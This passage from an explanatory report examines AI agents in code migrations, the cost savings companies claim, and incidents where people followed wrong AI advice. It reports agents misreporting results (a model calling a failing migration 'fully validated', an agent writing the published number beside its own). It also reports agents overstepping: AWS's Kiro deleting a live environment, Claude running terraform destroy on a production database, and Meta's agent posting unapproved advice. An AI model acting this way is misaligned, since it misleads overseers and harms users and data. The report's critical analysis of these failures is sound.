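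Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* test gives more reason for optimism. Agents have to rebuild a program without seeing its code, using only its documentation, some example tests and the ability to run it. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model than Opus 5, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), agents produced at least one perfect version for 17 of the 25 programs.

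So agents can finish long jobs exactly, but the conditions were easier than in Hong and colleagues' test. Epoch AI hid an average of 34% of the scored tests, and the agents could check their work against the rest as they went. Counting programs with at least one perfect version also ignores the failed attempts. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives Opus 4.7's overall success rate as 56%. The models may also have seen some of the original code in training, although they rebuilt several programs for which there was no sign of this.

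Success rates depend on the standard for success as well as the model. *XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on moving 20 machine-learning projects to both a different framework and a different type of chip. At its high effort setting, Opus 5 succeeded on 15 of the 20, compared with four of 20 at the same setting in Hong and colleagues' test. The two tests used different projects and different standards. In *XStack*, a migrated project had to reproduce the original's main published result within a tolerance, but didn't have to match thousands of small behaviours. An agent that failed by running the wrong experiment got another chance.

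Even with this looser target, the agents succeeded on 44 of 140 attempts. Their projects reached the right number 102 times, but AI judges rejected 56 of those results. In one case, the agent had written the published number into the results beside its own.

Cai and colleagues noticed that Opus 5, unlike the other models, ran the original experiment to the end and compared its result with the published one before handing a project in. Another model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored far below the published result but still called its migration "fully validated". Because an agent's own assessment may be very unreliable, a manager should ask to see the comparison with the old system.

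### The way back

None of these tests involved moving live sales data from one supplier's database to another's, as the ticket company would have to do. They do suggest that fixing the last few faults could take most of the time and money needed to return to the old database. The earlier example assumed that agents would complete the return after two months for $20,000, and that the mistake would cost the company $10,000 a month until then.

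Suppose instead that the agents' work is 99% right and two engineers, at $15,000 a month each, need another four months to find and repair the rest. The company then lives with the mistake for six months and pays $140,000 to move back, for a total loss of $200,000 instead of $40,000. With the other figures unchanged, the review before the original decision is worth $12,000, more than its $10,000 cost, so the head of engineering should not skip it.

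## Do companies get the migration results they report?

Companies have used agents to finish large migrations in days or weeks, so agents can do this work despite low pass rates in controlled tests. Their reported savings are less reliable because nobody observes what the work would have cost without the agents. Companies that sell the AI also reported some of the best-known savings.

### Bun's eleven days

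The most ambitious of these migrations was Bun's. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun. Anthropic therefore had good reasons to want the migration to succeed and to publicise it.

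Sumner wanted to get rid of memory errors. In Zig, programmers have to write code to release memory the program no longer needs. Bun's programmers sometimes forgot, so Bun used more and more memory. They also sometimes released the same memory twice, which could crash Bun. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a working program, rejects many such mistakes.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. He then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated each file and two others checked it for mistakes. About two minutes into the first full run, the agents began undoing each other's work, so he changed their instructions and started again. None of the code worked when the agents finished translating it. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes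 Sumner as saying that there were about 16,000 compiler errors. The agents fixed those and then went through the failing tests. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

Sumner adopted the new code on 14 May, after it passed every test on all six platforms. The tests make over a million checks, and he says he didn't skip or delete any of them. They are written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions.

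By 8 July, the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line both updated a record and checked the result. Rust drops such checks from the version that users receive, and the update disappeared with the check, so some developers could no longer see their changes appear live in the browser. In another case, a temporary number left in the new code by mistake cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

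More than a million checks had missed these faults. This is consistent with the *SWE Refactor Bench* results, in which agents searching for differences found at least one in most of the migrations that had passed every fixed check.

The AI use before 14 May would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That excludes Sumner's own time and everything his team has done since. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have taken about a year to do the rewrite by hand. Anthropic's guide to running migrations with Claude Code (2026) uses a much higher baseline, saying that million-line migrations used to cost $3 million to $4 million over four years, but gives no source. The table assumes that an engineer costs $300,000 a year.

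| What would have happened without the agents | Cost | Apparent saving after paying $165,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three engineers rewrite Bun in a year (Sumner) | $900,000 | $735,000 |
| A typical million-line migration (Anthropic) | $3–4 million | About $2.8–3.8 million |
| Nobody rewrites Bun | $0 | None: the rewrite costs $165,000 |

Anthropic's baseline also fits Bun poorly because the million lines are what the agents added. The program they replaced had about half as many.

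Sumner himself considers the last row the realistic one. He says his team would never have spent a year on a rewrite and would have kept fixing memory errors one by one. On that baseline, Bun paid $165,000 for a more stable program, minus whatever it now saves on fixing those errors. That may be an excellent purchase, but nobody had budgeted the $735,000.

### The objections of Zig's creator

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) accepts that Sumner did something Kelley had not thought the technology could do. Kelley created Zig, and his relationship with Sumner had broken down before the rewrite, so he is not a neutral judge either. But several of his objections are about evidence, and readers can assess them without taking sides.

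He asks why anyone should trust Bun's tests to catch the faults in a million lines of new code that people hadn't reviewed, when the same tests had missed so many memory errors in the old code. His doubt is partly justified. The migration was an easier task for the tests, because they only had to check that the new program behaved like the old one, faults included. But the regressions show that they missed some differences. Calling the code unreviewed is too strong, since agents reviewed every line and Sumner compared much of the new code with the old himself, though nobody can read a million lines carefully in 11 days.

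Kelley also argues that Bun could have made many of the improvements without leaving Zig. Sumner reports that Bun became 2% to 5% faster and attributes this to a technique for optimising code across languages. Kelley replies that Zig had supported the technique for as long as Bun had existed.

Sumner's own figures support Kelley's point about the size of the program. The Linux version shrank from 88 MB to 70 MB, but only 6.8 MB of that came from the initial rewrite, and the rest came from later improvements. Sumner says that even the 6.8 MB was largely due to Bun's overuse of one Zig feature, and Kelley says his team had been warning Bun about that feature for years.

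The case for Rust is stronger on memory, which was the reason for the rewrite. When Sumner had Bun assemble the same 60-part project 2,000 times in a row, the old Zig version ended up using 6,745 MB of memory and the new Rust version 609 MB. He says the team had tried to fix these memory leaks in Zig but had not adopted the changes, partly because Zig has no automatic clean-up and they were less confident that the changes were correct.

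Kelley answers that careful projects remove such errors by having engineers spend time looking for them. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, suggests that Bun could have put the same AI effort into improving its Zig code. Comparing the rewrite with that alternative would be the most useful test for a company considering a migration, because it would separate the benefit of using agents from the benefit of changing languages, but nobody has done this for Bun. If $165,000 worth of agents could have removed most of the memory errors from the Zig code, the change of language achieved much less than the published results suggest.

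Kelley adds that Sumner didn't say how long the new version takes to compile. The Zig compiler, which is about as large as the old Bun, takes 16 seconds to build from scratch and 90 milliseconds after a small edit. Bun's engineers may now have to wait longer after each edit, and no figure for the rewrite's cost includes that time.

### How Bun has fared since

The finished version, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, 98 days after Sumner adopted the new code. Sumner had announced a 7 July release. Piirainen, a developer who had moved all his work to Bun, lists the promised dates that were missed and calls the wait the longest gap between stable releases since 2022. He also found more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision. In the previous month, two automated accounts had made about 17,400 changes to the code, while Sumner had made 790.

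Piirainen was writing just before the release, so he couldn't yet judge the product he was pessimistic about. Some of the delay may have come from the many new features in Bun 1.4, and users could try a preview version in the meantime. But customers who needed a stable release had to wait over three months after the rewrite, and a company that plans around "11 days" could badly underestimate that wait.

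People outside Anthropic have reported good results. Prisma, which makes database tools, ran a script known to leak memory. On the old version of Bun, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds. On the Rust preview, it peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. The old version had also reliably locked up its database connections when a paused machine resumed, while the new one recovered in Prisma's tests. Prisma had a practical reason to look for faults because it was about to depend on Bun for one of its products.

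Other improvements are harder to credit to Rust. Allam (2026), in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*, reports that the software company Trigger.dev upgraded the Bun option it offers customers to version 1.4.4 in October, and that the package it installs on each machine became 25% smaller. The package shrank because the company removed Node.js, a rival to Bun that it had been including as well. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code's processor use fell by about half, but credits changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules its clean-up, which engineers could in principle have made in either language.

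Some early figures also changed. Anthropic's guide says Bun became 19% smaller on Linux and Windows. The August release was 10% to 17% smaller on those systems, depending on the type of computer, and about 1 MB larger on Macs. The difference matters little to Bun's users, but it shows the risk of using results from a preview version in a business case.

The number of regressions is uncertain for a similar reason. Sumner counted 19 six weeks before the stable release, when fewer people were using the new version, so 19 is a minimum. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) announced 202 fixes in September and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) another 166 in October. These totals can include faults that predate the rewrite and faults in new features, so they don't show that the rewrite went badly. Willison noticed that the announcement of Bun 1.4 played down the rewrite among its many new features. Releasing everything together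 makes it harder to tell which results came from the rewrite.

Overall, the agents carried out the migration well. Bun works, outside companies depend on it, and the memory errors its developers cared about most are gone. Gergely, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, thinks the result depended on a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, extremely robust tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it would work. The ticket company could probably find the money, but it would have more trouble finding someone who wrote the original system, or a million checks that work on both the old and new versions.

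### Moving tests at Airbnb and Uber

Several other well-known successes involved tests rather than the software customers use. Companies write tests with ready-made tools, and when a tool goes out of date, someone has to rewrite every test that depends on it. The work is dull and repetitive and seldom feels urgent, so companies put it off for years.

Gergely's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* describes how Airbnb moved 3,500 test files from one testing tool, Enzyme, to another, React Testing Library. Enzyme tests inspect one part of a web page from the inside, while React Testing Library tests check the page as it appears to a user, so converting a test takes more than replacing one command with another.

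Airbnb's engineers built a process that retried each file until it worked. It converted 75% of the files in four hours. They improved it, and after another four days it had converted 97%. Engineers then spent a week finishing the last 3%, about 105 files, with some help from AI. The project took six weeks. The conversion and final repairs took less than two of them, so most of the time presumably went into building the process. Airbnb estimated that doing it by hand would have taken 1.5 years of one engineer's time.

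Uber did something similar on a much larger scale. In four months, two engineers used AI to move 600,000 tests to a newer version of the testing tool JUnit, changing 1.25 million lines of code. At $300,000 a year each, their pay came to about $200,000, excluding the cost of the AI. Gergely says such a project was impractical before AI but doesn't estimate what it would have cost, so there is no saving to check. The account is still informative because it gives the number of engineers, the time they took and the work they finished.

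### Where Asana's $6 million came from

The work-management company Asana made the same move from Enzyme as Airbnb, with a much larger reported saving. According to OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex did the work, Asana removed Enzyme in two weeks for about $12,000, while its previous plan would have taken at least five years and cost roughly $6 million. Asana published its own account as part of what it calls a collaboration and partnership with OpenAI.

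The five years referred to calendar time rather than working time. Dan Ubilla, who leads Asana's Developer Productivity group, told Gergely that the company had classed the migration as "nice to have". Engineers did some of it when more important projects allowed, and at that pace they would have finished in about five years. They had already converted about a quarter of more than 4,000 files. Ubilla said they began in 2024, but the Dutch version of Asana's account, *We zijn in 2 weken van Enzyme overgestapt*, gives 2022.

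The $6 million was a rough estimate. Ubilla said the team took a generous guess at how long an engineer would need for one file, multiplied it by the 3,000 or more remaining files, added time for removing the old tool and multiplied the total by an engineer's hourly cost. This calculation leaves out how much faster engineers get with practice and the help that AI could already give, which Asana had used for the first part of the migration.

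Published explanations of the figure also differ. According to Gergely, OpenAI calculated it as four engineers working for five years at about $300,000 a year each. One version of Asana's account describes a dedicated team of three engineers working for five years, which would come to $6 million only if each engineer cost $400,000 a year. In another version, the $6 million covers more than the migration, including better test coverage and repairs to poor tests. Ubilla said the company had never planned for a team to work on the migration continuously.

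By comparison, Airbnb estimated that doing the work by hand would have taken 1.5 years of engineering time. At $300,000 a year, that would cost $450,000, less than a tenth of Asana's figure. If an engineer works 2,000 hours a year, OpenAI's version allows about 13 hours for each of Asana's 3,000 remaining files, while Airbnb's estimate allows about 51 minutes per file.

The $12,000 is too low as well, because it covers only the AI model and computing. Asana also used a week and a half of engineering time, worth about $8,700 at the same rate, which brings the total to about $21,000.

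| Baseline | Cost without the agent | Saving after paying $21,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Asana's estimate, as OpenAI reports it | $6,000,000 | $5,979,000 |
| Airbnb's estimate for 3,500 files | $450,000 | $429,000 |
| Airbnb's estimate, reduced to 3,000 files | $386,000 | $365,000 |
| Asana leaves the work undone | $0 | None: Asana pays $21,000 for a finished migration |

Using Airbnb's estimate, the saving is about a fourteenth of what OpenAI's figures imply, though the true saving could be higher. Asana started with the files that were easiest to convert or that engineers edited most, so the remaining files may have been harder to convert than Airbnb's. Asana also improved its tests along the way. Nobody tested Airbnb's estimate of 1.5 years, and some migrations by hand have cost millions. Gergely estimates that the software company Sentry spent $2 million to $4 million converting 95,000 lines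 from JavaScript to TypeScript before AI could help. About ten engineers worked on it over a year and a half.

The migration is still impressive. Asana did in two weeks what had taken Airbnb six with early-2025 models, and the $21,000 cost is a small fraction of even the lowest estimate for doing it by hand. A manager deciding only whether to give such a job to an agent doesn't need to know which baseline is right. The baseline matters when someone uses the saving to justify another decision, such as shrinking the engineering budget. A finance director who cut $6 million from the budget because of this migration would be removing money that Asana had never planned to spend on the migration.

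### What success stories leave out

A company that abandons a migration with agents has little reason to write about it, and the agents' vendor has even less. Suppose 100 companies try and ten do well enough to appear in published accounts. A reader sees the same ten stories whether 80 of the other 90 succeeded or failed. These stories can show that a result is possible, but not how likely another company is to get it.

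Published accounts also tend to leave out later work. Bun's $165,000 covers the period before its team adopted the code. Since then, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review, set up constant testing with random inputs, and begun gradually making the translated code look more like ordinary Rust. About 4% of the code is still in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations that Rust's compiler can't check for memory errors. Sumner expects that share to fall but says Bun will always need some unsafe code because it relies on software written in C and C++.

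The cost of that later work could change the result considerably. Suppose, as an invented example, that five engineers spent three months on repairs and clean-up after the rewrite. At $300,000 a year each, this would cost $375,000, more than twice as much as the AI, and would reduce the $735,000 saving in the first row of Bun's table to $360,000. A rewrite by hand would have needed repairs too, so a fair comparison would include them on both sides. It is unclear whether Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year includes them.

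It can also be hard to tell how much checking was done. OpenAI says an Asana engineer reviewed every change the agent proposed. If the whole week and a half of engineering time had gone into reading, the engineer would have had about 72 seconds for each of the 3,000 files. The actual time was shorter, because some of it must have gone into setting up the work. Many of the changes were probably repetitive enough for a quick look to be reasonable. But "an engineer reviewed every change" could describe anything from a thorough examination to a glance, and a chief executive might see this kind of assurance on a slide.

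Quick reviews are riskier when the code being moved is a test. If an agent breaks the ticket company's refund page, a test should fail, but if it converts the refund test into one that always passes, nothing fails and the company finds out only when customers stop getting their money back. Anthropic's guide sensibly recommends running the tests used to check a migration on deliberately broken code to make sure they fail. The same check would work for converted tests. It would also make a case study more convincing, because the number of files converted doesn't show whether the new tests still catch faults.

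Anthropic's second example shows how a migration's stated duration can leave out part of the checking. Mike Krieger, who co-leads its Labs team, moved an internal tool from Python to 165,000 lines of TypeScript "over a weekend". Agents compared the two versions in seven realistic scenarios until they matched in all seven. Claude then wrote more tests and ran them overnight for four nights in a row, fixing what broke. Four nights is longer than a weekend, so the stated duration probably covers only the main conversion.

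The benefits of Krieger's move were easy to measure. Preparing a new version of the tool for release used to take about half an hour, at eight minutes for each type of computer, and now takes about two seconds. The tool also starts six times faster. These measurements are better evidence than a saving in engineers' pay because they compare two programs that both exist. Krieger's team can time both, and an outsider with access could repeat the measurement. The pay saving for Bun depends on a comparison with a hand rewrite by three engineers that never happened.

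Anthropic also says that, with agents, the worst outcome of a migration is that a company deletes the new code and tries again. Krieger did this twice, keeping only the result of his third complete run. That would have been impractical when each run took a team a year. But the claim holds only until the company adopts the new code, because going back is harder after that.

### Who chose the migration?

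According to the companies' own accounts, people chose the migration in all these cases and agents carried it out. Sumner wrote Bun's first version, spent five years dealing with its memory errors, and considered C++ and stricter rules for the Zig code before choosing Rust. Asana's engineers had been replacing Enzyme for at least two years. Krieger's team wanted to stop waiting half an hour for every release. These cases therefore don't test agents' advice, even when the benefits are real.

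The choice to migrate was also unusually easy to defend in several of these cases. Enzyme no longer worked well with newer versions of the web software that Asana used, and Uber was leaving a version of JUnit that no longer had support. A company in that position knows it will have to move eventually and mainly needs to know when it has the resources to do so. The ticket company's old database works, so the agent has to be right that leaving it is worthwhile at all.

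Bun is one example of agents deciding what to work on, though on a much smaller scale. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying in August that most proposed changes to Bun now come from "Claude prompting Claude" rather than from people. Agents also turn faults found by the automated tests into proposed repairs, which people then review. These changes stay within a design that people have already chosen. The backlog of more than 5,000 proposals suggests that agents can produce them faster than a team can judge them, but it doesn't show how many were good.

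Anthropic's guide comes closer to asking for advice. It ends by telling readers to pick a system they have been tolerating and ask Claude what its migration would look like. This is a useful way to get a plan, but the reader has already suggested migrating, and Anthropic earns more if the migration goes ahead. A manager who wanted a recommendation would do better to describe the system's problems and ask for the cheapest way to fix each one, including fixes that don't require migrating.

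Suppose the ticket company's hosting bill is $1 million a year, so the agent's 30% saving is worth $300,000, and half of that comes from shutting down unused servers. The company could do that next week and keep its old database. The migration itself would then save only $150,000 a year, against a loss of $500,000 if it failed. The agent's arithmetic would be correct and its engineering might be flawless, but it would have compared the migration with changing nothing, even though the company had a cheaper way to get half the saving.

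## When wrong advice was followed

If the damage came from missing safeguards rather than trust in AI, the same wrong advice from a person should do the same damage. Nobody can rerun an incident with a colleague giving the advice, but the better accounts show which steps would have gone differently if one had.

### Amazon's shopping site

Roytburg reports that the *Financial Times* counted four high-severity incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026. One lasted six hours and stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. The newspaper's evidence that AI contributed was a document prepared for a meeting the following Tuesday. One version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. According to the newspaper, which saw both versions, somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

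Amazon replied that the meeting had covered a few unrelated outages, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. It also said that the newspaper had corrected parts of its first report.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's count of one covers outages within about a week, while the deleted reference covered several months. A change can also be AI-assisted without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer follows an agent's advice and makes the change by hand. Whoever deleted the reference could have been hiding an embarrassing fact or removing a claim that the evidence didn't support. NDTV, relaying a *Business Insider* report based on internal documents, links one outage to Amazon's coding assistant Q, but this could be the incident Amazon already acknowledges.

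It is also unclear how much harm the bad advice did. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* attributes the whole week of outages and lost orders to relying on AI without proper safeguards, but Amazon's statement doesn't identify which incident followed from the outdated wiki. Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon blamed the six-hour outage on a faulty code release, which may or may not have been the same event.

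If a colleague had given the engineer the same outdated advice and the engineer had followed it, Amazon's systems would have let the error spread just as far, so Amazon is right that its controls failed. It is harder to say whether the engineer would have avoided the mistake by asking a colleague. A colleague might have known that the procedure had changed, or said they had not used it for a year. But a colleague might have been just as wrong, and the engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki alone.

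Amazon says the tool "inferred" the advice from the wiki, so the error may have come partly from the inference and not only from the old page. Wharton calls the advice confident, but Amazon doesn't describe its tone. Without seeing the page and the tool's answer, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether the source or the wording made a difference.

The facts Amazon has published don't fully support its claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI". Better advice might have prevented the error, even if better controls might also have contained it.

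### An agent that deleted an environment

The December 2025 interruption at AWS is evidence about letting an agent act, rather than about following its advice. Four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

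Amazon says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling AI's involvement a "coincidence". Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had wider permissions than expected.

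The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. Engineers sometimes do this on purpose, because rebuilding a broken environment can be easier than repairing it. Amazon said the same issue "could occur" with any tool, but that doesn't show it was equally likely with all of them.

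Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that people can predict their colleagues fairly well but can't predict agents in the same way, because agents pursue goals by methods a person wouldn't consider. If so, an excessive permission could do no harm for years while only people held it, then cause an outage soon after an agent received it. Hochstein is mostly making a forecast, and he expects agents to handle many incidents successfully.

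The missing second approval matters more than the agent's reasoning. The *Financial Times* reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers in both incidents didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon's explanation that AI's involvement was a coincidence holds if the engineers could also have skipped that approval when working by hand. If they couldn't, using the agent removed a safeguard. Amazon's remark about unexpectedly wide permissions supports its explanation, but the published accounts don't establish whether it is correct.

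### Grigorev's database

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course provider DataTalks.Club, has explained in much more detail how he lost its live database in February 2026. The database held two and a half years of students' work. The AI agent that headlines blamed for the loss had also given him good advice, which he rejected.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes using Anthropic's Claude Code to move a second website to AWS. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud resources from written instructions and records the resources it controls in a state file. Claude advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He refused because sharing some resources would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

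He was working on a new laptop and had left the state file on his old computer. Without that record of the existing systems, Terraform began to create everything again. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he expected five or six new resources and saw about a hundred. Claude was already creating them, because he had turned off permission requests. He stopped it and told it to delete only the duplicates.

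Grigorev copied the old Terraform files to the laptop. He didn't notice that Claude had unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the one for the live course platform. Claude then said it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes every resource listed in the state file, because this would be cleaner and simpler than deleting resources one at a time. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run the command, which deleted the database and its automatic backups. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

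His two accounts of that last decision differ slightly. In the article, Claude announces what it will do and he doesn't stop it, while in the interview, Claude suggests the command and he agrees. The second version is closer to accepting advice, but in either case Claude didn't need his explicit approval because permission requests were turned off.

Grigorev therefore rejected Claude's sound advice to keep the projects separate, but deferred to it when it was wrong. A separate project would probably have prevented the loss, since he would have had no reason to bring the course platform's state file into it. That advice was the only recommendation about architecture in any of these incidents, and a rule to trust the agent less would not have helped him decide whether to follow it.

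If a colleague had suggested the same command, Grigorev might have agreed just as readily. The reasoning was sensible as long as the state file listed only duplicates. But a colleague who had just swapped the files might have said so, and Grigorev says that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the live state file into that folder and then run the command. He teaches Terraform and knew what the command would do, but his picture of the system was out of date because the agent had been changing it while he was busy on another computer.

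Speed and divided attention seem to have mattered more here than special faith in AI. Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, and thinks the fault was in his setup, which let it reach the live system. Deletion protection would probably have stopped the command whoever suggested it, which supports the case for safeguards. The incident also shows why he needed them more when he worked with an agent.

### Wrong advice on a forum at Meta

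The March 2026 incident at Meta is a better test than the Kiro or Grigorev incidents, because the agent's only direct change to the company's systems was to post an answer. The Information first reported the incident, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. A Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent replied on the forum without the engineer's approval, and an employee followed its advice. For almost two hours, staff could then see company and user data they had no permission to access.

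A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that a human could have posted the same wrong answer (*A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta*, 2026). The spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, as a disclaimer on the post and the employee's own reply showed. The spokesperson also said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks.

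ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the opposite interpretation. Nik Kairinos, who runs a company selling AI safety software, says the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, only "a human to trust its output". He has a commercial interest in that threat, but his description fits Meta's account. Following the advice without checking it was a commission error in Skitka's sense. In its defence, Meta blames a person instead of the agent, but that doesn't rule out over-trust.

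The disclaimer rules out one simple explanation, that the employee mistook the agent for an expert colleague. The employee knew the source and still made the mistake. The published accounts don't include the advice, so how confident or fluent it sounded is unknown.

The Verge points out that a human might have tested the advice before sharing it. The agent also posted its answer directly, so the engineer who had consulted it had no chance to read the answer first and decide not to pass it on. In this respect it mattered that the adviser was an agent, though Meta could have prevented the problem by restricting what the agent could post.

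According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned other problems that contributed to the breach, but didn't specify them. Sound advice might have prevented the incident, but so might fixing one of those problems.

### Urgent repairs in November

Outages in November 2026 at the US National Security Agency and several large banks are the strongest evidence that speed matters. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly implemented repairs for security flaws. AI tools had been finding flaws faster than companies could test the repairs. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

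Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a repair sees a recommendation but not the systems the repair would affect. The same would be true if a human security researcher had made the recommendation, but human researchers would probably have sent fewer recommendations, leaving more time to find out what each repair might break.

These outages don't show that anyone trusted AI too much. The tools may have been right about every flaw, and it isn't clear what they recommended doing about them. Waiting was also risky, because attackers could exploit a known flaw while a company tested its repair. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the disruption to closing a bridge to fix a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse. Under the rule for deciding when to check, a company might reasonably have skipped some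 tests and accepted an occasional outage.

### When the safeguard is a person

Amazon's argument works best for technical barriers, such as protection that must be removed before anyone can delete a database. But trust in the agent can weaken a safeguard that depends on a person's approval.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers who work with coding agents, 147 of whom knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. These 147 had about 2.8 times the other developers' odds of approving actions without close review, after adjustment for how much and how long they had used agents and how they had joined the survey. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 5.8, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

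Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who give agents more freedom may hear more about what can go wrong, and the adjustment may not have fully captured this. Still, the result gives companies little reason to expect that publicity about incidents at Amazon or Meta will make their own staff more careful.

Careful habits in one part of the job didn't always carry over to another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers on safety-critical work reported doing this more often than others for six of the seven types of action. Grigorev lost his database to a command, so a company could truthfully report that its engineers review all AI-written code and still have a problem like his.

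### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports usually follow damage, so they seldom cover good advice that engineers followed without trouble or bad advice that they caught in time. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) gives a rare example of bad advice caught in time. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit says an AI assistant wrote code that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about his company's systems, and that the code would have taken down the database if released.

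Success stories about good advice are just as selective as accounts of wrong advice. For example, Grafana Labs' *A tale of two incident responses* (2026) reports that the company's own AI assistant found the cause of a fault 3.5 times faster.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) gathered 547 confirmed failures of coding agents from public reports on GitHub and found that the most serious ones arose during ordinary work rather than deliberate misuse. This helps a company decide what to guard against, but a collection of failures alone can't provide a failure rate, however many incidents it includes.

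Because incident reports leave out advice that worked, they can make agents look less reliable than people when the agents are more reliable. Suppose the ticket company's engineers follow 2,000 recommendations from agents in a year and 500 from colleagues, and four of the agents' recommendations and two of the colleagues' cause outages. The incident reports would show twice as many outages from agents, but the agents' advice would have failed 0.2% of the time and the colleagues' 0.4%. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. The incidents it has acknowledged don't contradict this, but Amazon hasn't published the figures that would support it.

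A fair comparison would also separate different kinds of advice. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says that AI is superhuman at reading the records a system produces but still confuses correlation with causation when looking for the cause of a fault. During an outage, engineers could therefore have good reason to accept an agent's account of what happened but doubt its explanation of why.

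Incident reports are also biased towards mistakes that show up quickly. Grigorev saw his website fail the same evening, and Meta found its exposed data within two hours. A database that merely cost the ticket company too much each month would probably never lead to an incident report.

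## Which checks reduce misplaced trust?

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants earned money for right answers and learned at once when they were wrong. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice about twice as often as the other participants, but still followed most of it.

The 450 participants solved the same kind of puzzles with the same sort of rigged chatbot. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and saw whether an answer was right as soon as they submitted it. The other 212 got neither the money nor the feedback.

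| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| People who consult the chatbot reject its wrong advice | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| People who consult the chatbot follow its right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| People answer correctly when the chatbot is wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| People answer correctly when the chatbot is right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| People answer correctly without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

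With pay and feedback, people became better at using good advice as well as rejecting bad advice, which is unusual because several of the remedies below make people reject both. But much of the gain came from trying harder. People with pay and feedback did 22 points better than the others without the chatbot, but only 15 points better when the chatbot was available and wrong. Compared with how each group did alone, wrong advice therefore lowered their performance by 7 points more than it lowered the others'.

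Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so their experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback probably mattered more, because a bonus had no clear effect on the workers who checked emissions figures, and people who stood to lose money on film questions still did worse with AI than without it.

Architecture decisions offer almost no feedback of this kind. The puzzle chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a few rounds were enough to show it was unreliable. The ticket company will make one database decision and wait months for the result. The nearest substitute is to ask the agent for small predictions that an engineer can test the same day, such as how long last month's slowest sales report would take on the new database. Several bad predictions would be a useful warning, though good ones wouldn't prove that the company should move to the new database.

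### Deciding before reading the advice

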